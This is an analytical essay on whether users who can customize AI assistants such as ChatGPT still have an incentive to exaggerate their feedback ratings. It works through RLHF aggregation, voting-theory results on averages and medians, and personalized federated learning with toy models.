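# Why the default behavior of AI assistants stays worth fighting over when users can customize

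## Default behavior, pooled feedback and the reason to exaggerate

The default behavior of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is how it acts for a user who has changed no settings and given it no standing instructions. Companies shape that behavior partly with pooled feedback, which consists of ratings, comparisons and survey answers that they collect from many people and combine to train or adjust one shared model. Users who dislike the result can customize the assistant by picking another personality, writing standing instructions or letting it adapt to them based on earlier chats. People disagree about whether customization also gives users a reason to be honest in their feedback.

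Suppose a user slightly prefers blunt answers to gentle ones. On a five-point scale, he would honestly give a blunt answer a 4 and a gentle one a 3, but he gives every gentle answer a 1, hoping to make the assistant blunter. He is exaggerating, which means reporting a preference more extreme than his own in order to move the pooled result. If the company averaged the ratings of a hundred people, his 1 would make the average for gentle answers 0.02 points lower than an honest 3 would. The effect is tiny, but exaggerating took no extra effort, and it affects a model that far more than a hundred people use.

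The odd thing is that he could have opened the settings menu and chosen a blunter style for himself.

### How an assistant gets its default

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text using a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model that can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of behaving as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates ChatGPT, gives the next step as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

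Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard version. People see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. From these picks the developer fits a reward model, a scoring function that assigns each answer y a number r(y), on the assumption that

P(a person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

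Two answers with equal scores are each picked half the time, and with a gap of 2, the higher-scoring answer is picked about 88% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the penalty is weak, a small gap in score can shift a large share of the assistant's answers, so a small change to the reward model can have a large effect on the assistant.

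ChatGPT's training is more complicated than this. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users have been one such signal. They can also matter before a launch, when OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

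The written rules are the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and a cross-functional group approves them, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", so the gentleness that annoys our user is at least partly deliberate. The system prompt, which comes last, is text that the provider places before the conversation and can edit within hours without retraining anything.

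Of these ingredients, only the comparisons, the ratings and the test-user data are pooled feedback. The provider chooses the example answers, the rules, the system prompt and how much weight each signal gets, and decides whether to launch. Thumbs-down ratings, however many there are, have no effect if the provider gives them no weight. OpenAI's account lists the kinds of signal but not their weights, so outsiders can't work out how far a given amount of feedback moves the default.

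According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, even users who have opted out of training can easily join the pool by clicking thumbs up or down, and the whole conversation may then be used for training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also reserves the right to train on thumbs feedback, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material. Anthropic first removes the link to the user's ID and does not combine the feedback with that user's other conversations. This protects privacy but probably also makes it harder to notice when one person rates every gentle answer as terrible. More generally, *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that the usual checks on paid annotators, such as contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers, are infeasible with anonymous users.

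Most users contribute no feedback to the pool, and they get a default that other people's clicks helped to set.

### Free of charge and free of effort

ChatGPT users who want bluntness can choose a style that suits them. OpenAI's help page for personalities lists six alternatives to the default, including "Candid", for plain-spoken input, and "Efficient", for direct answers without extra words. On the web, users pick one from a dropdown under Personalization in the profile menu. They can also write their own standing instructions, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says are available on all plans, with a limit of 1,500 characters on free accounts. In December 2025, OpenAI added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* found on both a free and a paid account.

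Switching styles takes some effort and attention, though no money. The user also has to suspect that the gentle tone is a setting and not simply how these systems talk, and then choose among the styles without quite knowing what else will change. Opt-out cost is whatever effort, attention or uncertainty keeps a person on a default. Researchers infer it from behavior, "as if" it were a price. A minute in a menu won't deter someone who hates gentle answers, but it may be enough to deter someone who would mildly prefer blunt ones and has never thought about it.

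There are also things no style setting can change. A ChatGPT personality changes how the assistant communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to never letting customization override principles above the "guideline" level, which is where tone and style sit. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, which OpenAI wants the assistant to set aside only when a user explicitly asks. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, always apply. Bluntness is therefore about the easiest thing to customize.

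### The argument

Here is the argument that exaggerating feedback can be worthwhile even though customization is free, with the kind of evidence that bears on each premise.

1. Most users keep the default. Field studies of defaults bear on this, and so do counts of how many people change the settings of software and assistants.
2. Pooled feedback shapes the default. The evidence is providers' own accounts of training, together with cases in which a deployed assistant changed after feedback.
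3. Some contributors have a stake in where the default lands, for their own use or for the sake of what others get. Experiments can test whether people care about this, and whether they shade their answers when they do.
4. The aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many reports into one result, rewards extreme reports. Formal models and theorems can establish this for a given rule; whether a deployed assistant uses such a rule is a question of fact.
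5. So customization does not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

This conclusion establishes only that an incentive exists. People may not act on it, and it may be too small to bother with. The incentive also changes once a contributor customizes. Suppose our user has switched to "Candid". The default now affects his own chats only where his settings do not follow him. Otherwise, he has a reason to move it only if he cares about what everyone else gets. Perhaps he thinks gentle answers make people soft, or he is tired of reading colleagues' emails that a gentle assistant drafted. If he does care, then the more people stay on the default, the more he achieves by moving it.

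At least one provider, OpenAI, thinks defaults matter even when users can customize. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a survey of more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, grants that no single set of behaviors will suit everyone and points to the company's investment in personalization, but adds that "the defaults of a model are powerful". This is good evidence of what a provider believes, and a provider can see its own usage data. But the post gives no figures for the claim, and it was written to explain why the company was asking the public about defaults.

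The incentive to exaggerate is easiest to see with averaged ratings, because a lower rating always lowers the average and a contributor doesn't need to know anything about the others. Comparisons work differently, because picking between two answers doesn't show how bad the rejected one is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on comparisons from people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward misreporting, so training on comparisons can reward it too.

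Suppose a hundred contributors compare three answers, one gentle, one blunt and one rambling, and everyone honestly puts the rambling one last. Gentle beats blunt by 52 to 48. Gentle then wins 76% of its comparisons on average and blunt 74%, so gentle ranks first. Now suppose five of the 48 people who prefer blunt claim that the gentle answer is even worse than the rambling one. Gentle falls to 73.5% and blunt stays at 74%, so blunt ranks first, although gentle still beats each of the other answers head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of outcome among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favors compromise answers to which no group strongly objects. A contributor who understands this can hurt an answer by claiming to object to it strongly. But the five needed to know that the race was close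 and that it included a rambling answer, which someone clicking thumbs in ChatGPT does not know.

Comparisons also tend to give strong feelings too little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on comparisons teaches the assistant to drop the subject, which badly hurts the few who need the information. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would keep the grants in, because it accounts for how much those few care, but it would give the same weight to anyone who pretended to care that much. I don't think a company that wants to know how strongly people feel can fully avoid this problem if it cannot check what they report.

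A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that two published RLHF methods for people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In their model, exaggerating means picking as if one's preference were stronger than it is. Someone who slightly prefers blunt answers might honestly pick the blunt one 60 times in 100, but exaggerate by picking it nearly every time. For a proof about one of the methods, they constructed a worst case in which a single strategic contributor almost completely ruins the result for everyone. We can't infer much from it about the damage one person could do to ChatGPT, but it shows that we can't assume such methods are safe from exaggeration by design.

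### The opposing view

The objection to this argument starts with the same user, who wants blunt answers and can choose them from the menu. Once he has done so, he gains nothing from false ratings, and even a slight distaste for lying should be enough to stop him. If everyone can have their own version without giving anything up, nobody needs to distort the shared default, and it matters very little.

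Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, most fully states the reasoning behind this view, using an example close to ours. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, training on the average produces a direct assistant that serves the 40% badly. Personalization would give the minority its caveats while the majority keeps its directness, which is a Pareto improvement because some people are better off and no one is worse off. By this reasoning, the two groups would have nothing left to fight over. Park (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, similarly divides the problem, developing one approach that personalizes and another that aggregates, and addresses untruthful feedback under aggregation.

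*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) also offers some formal support for the claim that personal versions can serve people well. It models a market of AI providers whose aims differ from their users' aims. If providers can commit to treating different users differently, then under a certain condition on the market, every user does as well as with a fully aligned model. But the result concerns companies' incentives, and the model doesn't include contributors or their reports, so it leaves open whether people would stop caring about the shared version.

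The opposing view is right about a person who cares only about their own chats and can switch without effort. How many contributors are like that is an empirical question. The view may also grow stronger with time, because Gârbacea envisions an assistant that learns each user's preferences from ordinary conversation, rather than from menus, and applies them automatically. If that worked well, most users would leave the default without doing anything, and the premise that most people keep it would be false. The assistant would still need some initial behavior for new users, a difficulty Gârbacea acknowledges.

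Gârbacea also says that how an assistant handles factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties "must remain universal", whatever an individual user prefers. People who disagree about what the universal rules should be cannot each choose their own version, so a settings menu gives them no reason to report their preferences more moderately.

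## A model of exaggeration when customizing is free

Whether a free settings menu takes away the reason to exaggerate depends on what a contributor still has riding on the default. A toy model, made up for illustration, helps to pin this down. Put the assistant's style on a scale from 0, the gentlest, to 1, the bluntest. Each of n contributors reports a number r on this scale, and the company sets the default, d, to the mean of the reports. A contributor whose ideal default is p then suffers a loss of

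a(d − p)²,

where a is the stake, or how much the contributor cares where the default lands. Because of the square, a default twice as far from the ideal is four times as bad.

Real training is much messier than this model. But in both the model and real pooled feedback, each contributor has a little influence, the company can't check a report against the contributor's true opinion, and the rating scale has a minimum and a maximum.

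### When a false report costs nothing

Write m for the mean of the other contributors' reports. To land the default exactly on p, a contributor would have to report

r = p + (n − 1)(p − m).

Suppose one of a hundred contributors has an ideal of 0.6 and the others average 0.5. To get his ideal, he would have to report 10.5, but the scale stops at 1, so 1 is the best he can do. The stake, a, doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies the whole loss. The same report minimizes the loss whether a is a thousand or a thousandth.

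In an example with five contributors, three have an ideal of 0 and two have an ideal of 0.6. If everyone reports honestly, the default is 0.24. The three who want 0 can't do better than report 0. The other two both report 1, because even then the default only reaches 0.4, which is still lower than they want. These reports are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by changing only their own report. The two who exaggerate are better off than under honesty, but if all five have the same stake, the group's combined loss is about 30% higher.

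Suppose users can customize, and the contributors care about everyone who stays on the default. Each contributor's stake is twelve times as large if 60% of users keep the default as it is if 5% do, but the five reports and the resulting default of 0.40 are the same in both cases. In this model, making customization easier changes the reports or the default only if it reduces some contributor's stake to zero.

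Free customizing removes the incentive to exaggerate for a contributor who cares only about his own assistant. He has a = 0, so every report is equally good for him, and even a slight preference for honesty keeps him truthful. If all five contributors were like this, the default would be 0.24 and the opposing view would be entirely right.

The sudden jump at zero is hard to believe, though, because it means that someone who barely cares about the default exaggerates as much as someone who cares intensely. This version of the model predicts the jump because it assumes that lying carries no penalty. I'll drop that assumption after looking at what economists have proved with it.

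### How far exaggeration moves an average

Economists call the game with free customization average voting. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that it has exactly one equilibrium outcome. In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal is above the outcome votes 1 and everyone whose ideal is below it votes 0. Only a voter whose ideal equals the outcome may vote for something in between.

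They also give a way to calculate the outcome. With equal weights, it is the median of a list made up of the n ideals and the fractions 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. For our five contributors the list is 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, and the median is 0.4, as before. Renault and Trannoy's example has four voters with ideals of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The outcome is 0.5, the same as under honest voting, because the two voters who exaggerate upward cancel out the two who exaggerate downward.

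So the default can stay where it was even if everyone exaggerates. Exaggeration did damage among our five people because those with an ideal of 0 had no room to exaggerate, while those with an ideal of 0.6 could raise their reports by 0.4. Exaggeration benefits the people whose honest reports leave the most room in the direction they want to push the default.

*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives bounds on how far exaggeration can shift the outcome in large populations. If μ is the average of people's true ideals, the equilibrium outcome lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. For a true average of 0.5, that means between about 0.29 and 0.71, so exaggeration can shift the outcome by at most about 0.21. The largest shift the bounds allow for any true average is 0.25, when the average is 0.25 or 0.75.

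A quarter of the scale is a lot for an assistant's tone, but much less than one might fear when nearly every voter lies. An average holds up fairly well because neither side can exaggerate past the ends of the scale. In one of Renault and Trannoy's examples, 60% of the population has ideals spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% wants exactly 0.4. The true average is 0.28 and the equilibrium outcome is 0.4, so the largest group of like-minded voters gets exactly what it wants.

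The people who lose from exaggeration can't get the others to agree to stop if the winners understand the game. Renault and Trannoy point out that no group can do better by changing its votes together. Among our five people, an agreement to vote honestly would move the default from 0.40 back to 0.24, so the two who want 0.6 would refuse it.

French firms provide some real-world evidence of extreme voting. They must pay a training tax but may choose which schools or training programs receive it, and their choices together determine how the money is shared out, much as in an average vote. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, particularly small ones, typically give everything to one institution although they could split it. That fits the theory, but small firms might also do it to avoid filling in a longer form. In a laboratory test that Renault and Trannoy cite, people misreported less than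 the theory predicts.

The proofs so far assume that voters know each other's ideals, but users rating an assistant don't. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Suppose n contributors have equal influence, and each knows only that the others' ideals are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. With five contributors, anyone whose ideal is below 0.4 reports 0, and anyone whose ideal is above 0.6 reports 1. With a thousand, only those whose ideals are within 0.0005 of the middle report anything other than 0 or 1.

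Li and colleagues also allow for a fixed background influence that no player controls. This can represent a company's written rules, example answers and system prompt, which also shape the default. In their model, giving feedback less weight makes people less honest, because a player with less influence has to exaggerate more to have the same effect on the default. Since the model doesn't penalize lying, players have no reason to limit how much they exaggerate.

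These results are about averages, while companies fit models to feedback. The same thing happens with the simplest kind of fitted model, a straight line. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) includes a case with two people, who want results of 0.4 and 0.5. If both report honestly, the result is 0.45. In equilibrium they report 0 and 1, and the result is 0.5, exactly what the second person wanted. Reward models are far more complicated than straight lines, and no one has shown that they produce the same equilibrium. But abandoning the average doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that two methods are open to it, and one of them aims to serve the least satisfied labeler.

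A mean still has advantages. Li and colleagues note that it can give better estimates than the alternatives, gives people with unusual views a voice, and is easier to explain to the public than a strategyproof rule based on the median.

### When a false report has a cost

Most people dislike lying at least a little, and some would feel silly giving a decent answer one star. So let a false report cost the contributor k(r − p)², in addition to the loss from the default. He now pushes his report away from the truth until a further step would cost him as much as it gains. Raising his report by some amount raises the default by only 1/n of that amount, so the balance comes at

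k(r − p) = (a/n)(p − d).

Substituting for d gives the amount by which he exaggerates:

r − p = a(n − 1)(p − m) / (n²k + a),

as long as the scale has room for it.

Now the stake matters, so we need to know what goes into it. Let a contributor's concern for his own chats be 1. Say that he cares w as much about the chats of each other user, that a share s of users keeps the default, and that there are N users altogether. If he has customized his own assistant, his stake in the default is

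a = w·s·N.

Suppose a thousand contributors shape an assistant for a million users. One contributor has an ideal of 0.6 and the others report 0.2 on average, so p − m = 0.4. He cares a thousandth as much about a stranger's chats as about his own. Let k = 1, so misreporting his ideal by the full length of the scale bothers him as much as getting answers that far from it.

| Contributor | Stake | Exaggeration | Report |
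|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about others; 90% of users keep the default | 900 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Cares about others; 10% of users keep the default | 100 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Cares only about his own chats and keeps the default | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.6004 |
| Cares only about his own chats and has customized | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Here customization greatly weakens the incentive to exaggerate. When the share of users on the default falls from 90% to 10%, the contributor exaggerates about a ninth as much. With k = 0, he would have reported 1 in both cases. So for contributors who care about others, the opposing view holds only if most users leave the default and the contributors are reluctant to make false reports.

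When the stake is small compared with n²k, as it is in all these cases, the formula is close to

w · s · (N/n) · (p − m) / k.

N/n is the number of users per contributor, which is a thousand in the example. If the company asked 100,000 people instead of 1,000, there would be ten users per contributor, and the exaggeration would drop to 0.0036 even with 90% of users on the default. In this model, giving feedback less weight also reduces exaggeration. If feedback supplied a tenth of the default and the company's own choices supplied the rest, a contributor would exaggerate about a tenth as much for the same distance between his ideal and the default. Li and colleagues got the opposite result because their model doesn't make a large lie more painful than a small one.

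I chose these numbers for illustration, and I am least sure of k. A false rating takes one click, while the default may affect the contributor's chats for months. If k were 0.001 instead of 1, even the self-interested contributor who keeps the default would exaggerate by about 0.40 and report almost 1. Customization also helps him the most, because he has no stake in the default once he changes his own settings.

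### Caring about a million strangers

The stake reaches 900, even for someone who cares so little about each stranger, because it adds up a thousandth of a concern over 900,000 people. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) used the same kind of sum in *Voting as a Rational Choice* to explain why people vote. The chance that one vote decides a large election is tiny, roughly proportional to one over the number of voters, so voting only for personal gain isn't worth the time. But the good that the better candidate could do grows with the size of the population. For a voter who cares even slightly about everyone else, these two effects roughly cancel, so voting can be worthwhile however large the country is.

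Someone who contributes to pooled feedback is certain to move the default a tiny distance, while a voter has a tiny chance of changing the election result. In both cases, each person's influence shrinks as more people take part, and the benefit grows with the number of people affected. A large share of the people affected by a national election vote in it, but an assistant may have a thousand users for every person whose feedback counts. Each contributor would then have more influence over other people's lives than a voter does.

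But a contributor who exaggerates to help strangers has to lie, while a voter choosing between two candidates can help the one they prefer by voting honestly. Someone who cares about a million strangers might also be more reluctant to submit a false rating, in which case w and k would rise together.

The sum also assumes that a contributor's concern adds up across users. A contributor might instead have a general wish for people to get good answers that is no stronger for a billion users than for a million. In that case a stops growing with N, and the incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the pool of contributors grows.

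A contributor who cares about other users may want them to have whatever they like best. If he also believes that the others' reports are honest and typical of users in general, the default he wants for them is close to m. The gap p − m then disappears, and so does his reason to exaggerate, however large his stake. The argument applies only to contributors who think they know better than other users what is good for those users, or who are affected by what other users' assistants produce, like the man who is tired of reading his colleagues' gently drafted emails. Such people surely exist, but they are a narrower group than people who care about others.

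### Exaggerating because others do

People have more reason to exaggerate when others do. Suppose the gentle side exaggerates too, which lowers the mean of the others' reports from 0.2 to 0.1. The distance between our man's ideal and that mean grows from 0.4 to 0.5. His taste hasn't changed, but with a stake of 900 he now wants to exaggerate by 0.45 instead of 0.36. That would take his report to 1.05, so he reports the top of the scale.

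Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, call this response counter-exaggeration. They imagine a company board whose members each investigate one aspect of a project, such as its cost or its risk, and report a score. The board averages the scores to decide how much to invest. Everyone wants the decision to reflect the facts, but each member is also known to be biased for or against the project. In equilibrium, and as long as the scale has room, each member adds to the honest score

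n × (own bias) + (the total by which the others are expected to under-report).

With five members, someone who wants the decision to be 0.1 higher than the facts justify adds 0.5 to his report. The second term is the counter-exaggeration. If he expects the others to under-report by 0.3 in total, he adds another 0.3, which gives them a reason to under-report further.

The model has no penalty for misreporting, so without limits on the scores, members would keep exaggerating to counter one another. Rausser and colleagues proved that if members may report any number at all, there is no equilibrium in which each follows a definite reporting rule. With limits, there is exactly one such equilibrium. In it, every member, with at most one exception, reports the highest or lowest allowed score for some of the facts they might find.

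They also found that exaggeration by itself does little harm to the board's decision, because members who know each other's biases can predict it and offset it. The harm comes when an exaggerated score hits the end of the scale. An enthusiast then gives a 1 for several different honest scores, and nobody can tell which one he had in mind.

That makes a narrower scale a poor remedy. Rausser and colleagues show, for the kinds of board they study in detail, that widening a scale that already covers every honest score makes nobody better or worse off, while narrowing it until it cuts off some honest scores makes everyone worse off. But Renault and Trannoy suggest restricting votes when the true average lies near one end and people nearer the center have too much power. Our five contributors are such a case. If the company capped reports at 0.6, they would report 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and the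 default would return to the honest 0.24. But the company could pick the right cap only if it already knew what people wanted.

The toy model with a penalty for lying has a similar property. If everyone has the same stake and the same k, and no one hits an end of the scale, the exaggerations cancel exactly and the default equals the honest mean. When stakes differ, the exaggerations may not cancel. Suppose half of a thousand contributors want a blunt default of 0.6 and half want a gentle one of 0.2, so the honest default is 0.40. The gentle half customize, stop caring about the default and report honestly. The blunt half still care about everyone else, with a stake of 900 each, and the default rises to about 0.46 because only they still exaggerate.

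Rausser and colleagues point to LIBOR as an example of this exaggeration outside a model. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate calculated by averaging banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs after discarding the extremes. Banks on the panel had an interest in the result, and accusations of manipulation led to huge settlements. This is good evidence that people will distort their reports to move an average when a lot of money depends on it. It is weaker evidence about users who rate responses with a thumbs up or down, because they are far more numerous and mostly have little to gain. Rausser and colleagues grant that many people who write online reviews, perhaps most, don't act strategically even when they could.

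### Users who leave

The stake formula treats the share of users on the default as fixed, but that share depends on where the default is set, because people are more likely to change the settings when the assistant annoys them. A contributor who moves the default too far therefore loses users he was trying to reach.

Suppose users' ideals are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. A user accepts any default within 0.3 of his ideal, and otherwise customizes the assistant to match his ideal exactly. The tolerance of 0.3 represents the opt-out cost, which field studies have tried to measure for savings plans. The table shows what happens as the default moves toward the blunt end.

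| Default | Share of users who keep it | Average style that users actually get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.50 |

A contributor who wanted everyone to get the bluntest answers possible would do best with a default of 0.7. Above 0.7, he loses more from the users who leave than he gains from those who stay, and a default of 1 achieves nothing.

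The result is even worse for him if users' ideals are spread evenly over the whole scale, because moving the default from 0.4 to 0.6 then leaves the average style unchanged. Users with ideals between 0.3 and 0.7 keep the default and get blunter answers. Those between 0.1 and 0.3 leave it and get gentler answers than before. Some users who had chosen a very blunt style return to the default because it is now close enough, so their answers become gentler too. When tastes vary this much and everyone leaves at the same distance from their ideal, there is little reason to fight over the default, even for people who care about other users. That is a stronger conclusion than defenders of the opposing view usually argue for.

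Exit limits where a contributor wants the default to land, but it doesn't directly limit how much he exaggerates. Someone who would settle for 0.7 and sees the others averaging 0.5 still reports 1 if there is no penalty for lying. If there is a penalty, he exaggerates less, because each step toward 0.7 gains him less than the one before.

People do seem less likely to keep a default when it is extreme. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied a British firm that signed new employees up to save 12% of their pay for retirement. A year after joining, only 25% were still at the default rate, compared with about half in earlier studies of plans with lower defaults. The 12% rate was probably a bad choice for most employees, since the employer matched only contributions above 12%. But the study covered a single firm and had no comparison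 group, so we can't be sure how many employees changed their rate because the default was high.

An experiment with office thermostats also supports this. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) found that lowering the default by 1°C reduced the temperatures people chose by more than lowering it by 2°C did. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were also less affected by the default. However, office workers easily notice the cold, whereas a user may never notice that an assistant is gentler than he would like.

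Some people keep a default that suits them badly. In the firm that Beshears and colleagues studied, the employees who stayed at the 12% default earned about a third less than one would predict from the savings rates and salaries of the others. Among employees who opted out, the lower-paid chose rates further from 12% than the better-paid did. This suggests that the lower-paid employees who stayed did so because they found it harder to make an active decision, rather than because 12% was close to what they wanted. If the same holds for assistants, some of the people an extreme default suits least would still keep it, and a contributor who cares about them would still have a reason to move it.

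People can also change one default and keep another. Two thirds of the firm's employees kept the default investments for their whole first year, though most of them had already changed their savings rate. They may have had some idea how much they wanted to save but very little idea how to invest it. Similarly, a user who switches to blunter answers may never think about how readily the assistant disagrees with him.

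## Median rules and learning algorithms that combine shared and personal models

The standard remedy for exaggeration under averaging is to set the default at the median, the middle report when all are sorted. This works for contributors with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one ideal default and never benefits when the default moves away from it in either direction.

When the default is the median report, a contributor can never gain by lying about his ideal. If the median is above his ideal, lowering his report changes nothing, and raising it past the median can only move the default further from what he wants. The same holds in reverse if the median is below his ideal.

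A contributor doesn't even need to guess what the others will report. Duncan Black first showed this in 1948, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023). *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) then described all the rules with this property. Every strategyproof rule that treats contributors alike and could produce any default takes the median of their reports together with some fixed ballots that the organizer adds.

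The plain median can leave the group worse off than the exaggeration it prevents. Three of the five contributors in the averaging model wanted 0 and two wanted 0.6, so the median is 0, as it would be if the two had not taken part. The contributors' squared distances from that default add up to 0.72, compared with 0.56 when the company took the mean and the two exaggerated.

Fixed ballots can repair this. If the company adds ballots at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it gets the list from Renault and Trannoy's calculation, so the default is 0.4, the same as the mean when people exaggerated. The default is no better, but everyone can now report honestly, and the company learns what people want.

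### When customizing spoils the median

Letting users customize doesn't undermine the median rule if each contributor cares only about his own chats. A contributor switches style once the default is far enough from his ideal, and then he no longer cares where the default is. Moving the default away from his ideal still never helps him.

Things are different for someone who cares what other people get, because that depends on who leaves the default. Suppose there are two equally large groups of users, whose ideal levels of bluntness are 0.3 and 0.9. Users keep any default within 0.2 of their ideal and otherwise customize the assistant to match their ideal. A contributor wants everyone to have the bluntest style, 1, and his loss is the sum of the squared distances between 1 and the style each group ends up with.

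| Default | What the 0.3 group gets | What the 0.9 group gets | Contributor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 (customized) | 0.9 (customized) | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 (customized) | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 (customized) | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 (customized) | 0.9 (customized) | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 (customized) | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.3 (customized) | 1 | 0.49 |

His best default is 0.5, the bluntest the gentle group will accept. Above that, the gentle group rejects the default. At 0.7 he also makes things worse for the blunt group, who now settle for a default gentler than the style they would have chosen. From 0.7 to 1 things improve again, because the blunt group keeps the default and gets blunter answers. His preferences therefore have two peaks, at 0.5 and 1.

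Now suppose the other reports keep the median between 0.7 and 1, as they would if the only two other contributors reported 0.7 and 1. If he truthfully reports 0.5, the default is 0.7 and he loses 0.58. If he reports 1, the default is 1 and he loses 0.49. He therefore does better by exaggerating, even though the company uses the median.

Without customization, everyone would get the default, so his ideal default would be 1 and he could report it truthfully. In this example, he has a reason to misreport under the median rule only because users can opt out of the default.

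The median is only safe from manipulation if contributors say which default they would choose, and he would choose 0.5. If a survey instead asked how blunt people's assistants should be, 1 would be his honest answer, since he wants everyone to have the bluntest style.

He is taking a risk, though. If the other reports lie on either side of 0.5, an honest report would put the default exactly where he wants it, and reporting 1 instead would increase his loss by at least 0.23. Exaggerating can reduce his loss by at most 0.09, so he should do it only if he is fairly sure that the default will end up high anyway. He also has little to gain in a large pool, because the middle reports tend to be close together. Moving the default from 0.80 to 0.81, for example, would reduce his loss by less than 0.004. A bloc of like-minded contributors could move it much further.

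In the top row of the table, where the other reports confine the median to between 0 and 0.2, his best report is 0, the gentlest on the scale. A default that gentle leads both groups to customize, and he prefers what they choose for themselves to what a default of 0.2 would give them. This sabotage works only if people leave a bad default, and some of the employees Beshears and colleagues studied did not.

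The second peak at the blunt end appears because the gentle users all leave together. When users' ideals were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 in the averaging model, users left gradually and the second peak didn't appear. We would need data on real users to know how much their tastes cluster, and on which traits.

### A shared model and a personal model for everyone

The median needs everyone to state a number, while AI systems mostly learn from examples. Personalized federated learning is a family of methods that train a shared model and a personal model for each user at the same time. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied what a dishonest user can do to such a system. Training minimizes

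Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σₙ R(ρ, θₙ).

Here θₙ is the personal model of user n, Dₙ is the data the user supplied, and ρ is the shared model. Lₙ measures how badly the personal model fits the user's data, and R penalizes differences between the personal and shared models. A common choice for R is the squared distance, λ‖ρ − θₙ‖², where a larger λ keeps the two models closer together.

Each data point adds to Lₙ, so a user who supplies a lot of data outweighs the penalty and gets a model of their own. A user with little data leans on the shared model. To see how this works, shrink each model to a single number for bluntness, and let the misfit be the squared distance between θₙ and the user's ideal, once for every rating. With m ratings and an ideal of p, the personal model is

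θ = (m·p + λρ) / (m + λ).

Suppose λ = 10, the shared model is at 0.2 and a user's ideal is 0.6. With no ratings, the user gets 0.2. Ten ratings bring the personal model to 0.4, and a thousand bring it to almost 0.6. This is the effortless customization that defenders of the opposing view hope for, with the shared model as the default.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in this setup, with linear or logistic regression (two simple kinds of model), anyone who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model as close as they like to the one they prefer, whatever the other users do. But they also proved that with the squared penalty, a single strategic user can steer the shared model to any target.

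Both can be true because the squared penalty makes the shared model the mean of the personal models, and a single extreme enough personal model can move the mean anywhere. If ten honest users with plenty of data want 0.2 and an eleventh wants the shared model at 0.6, the eleventh can get it there with a personal model at 4.6. The averaging model gives the same figure, but its scale ended at 1, so the eleventh user could not go that high. The numbers inside a model usually have no such limit.

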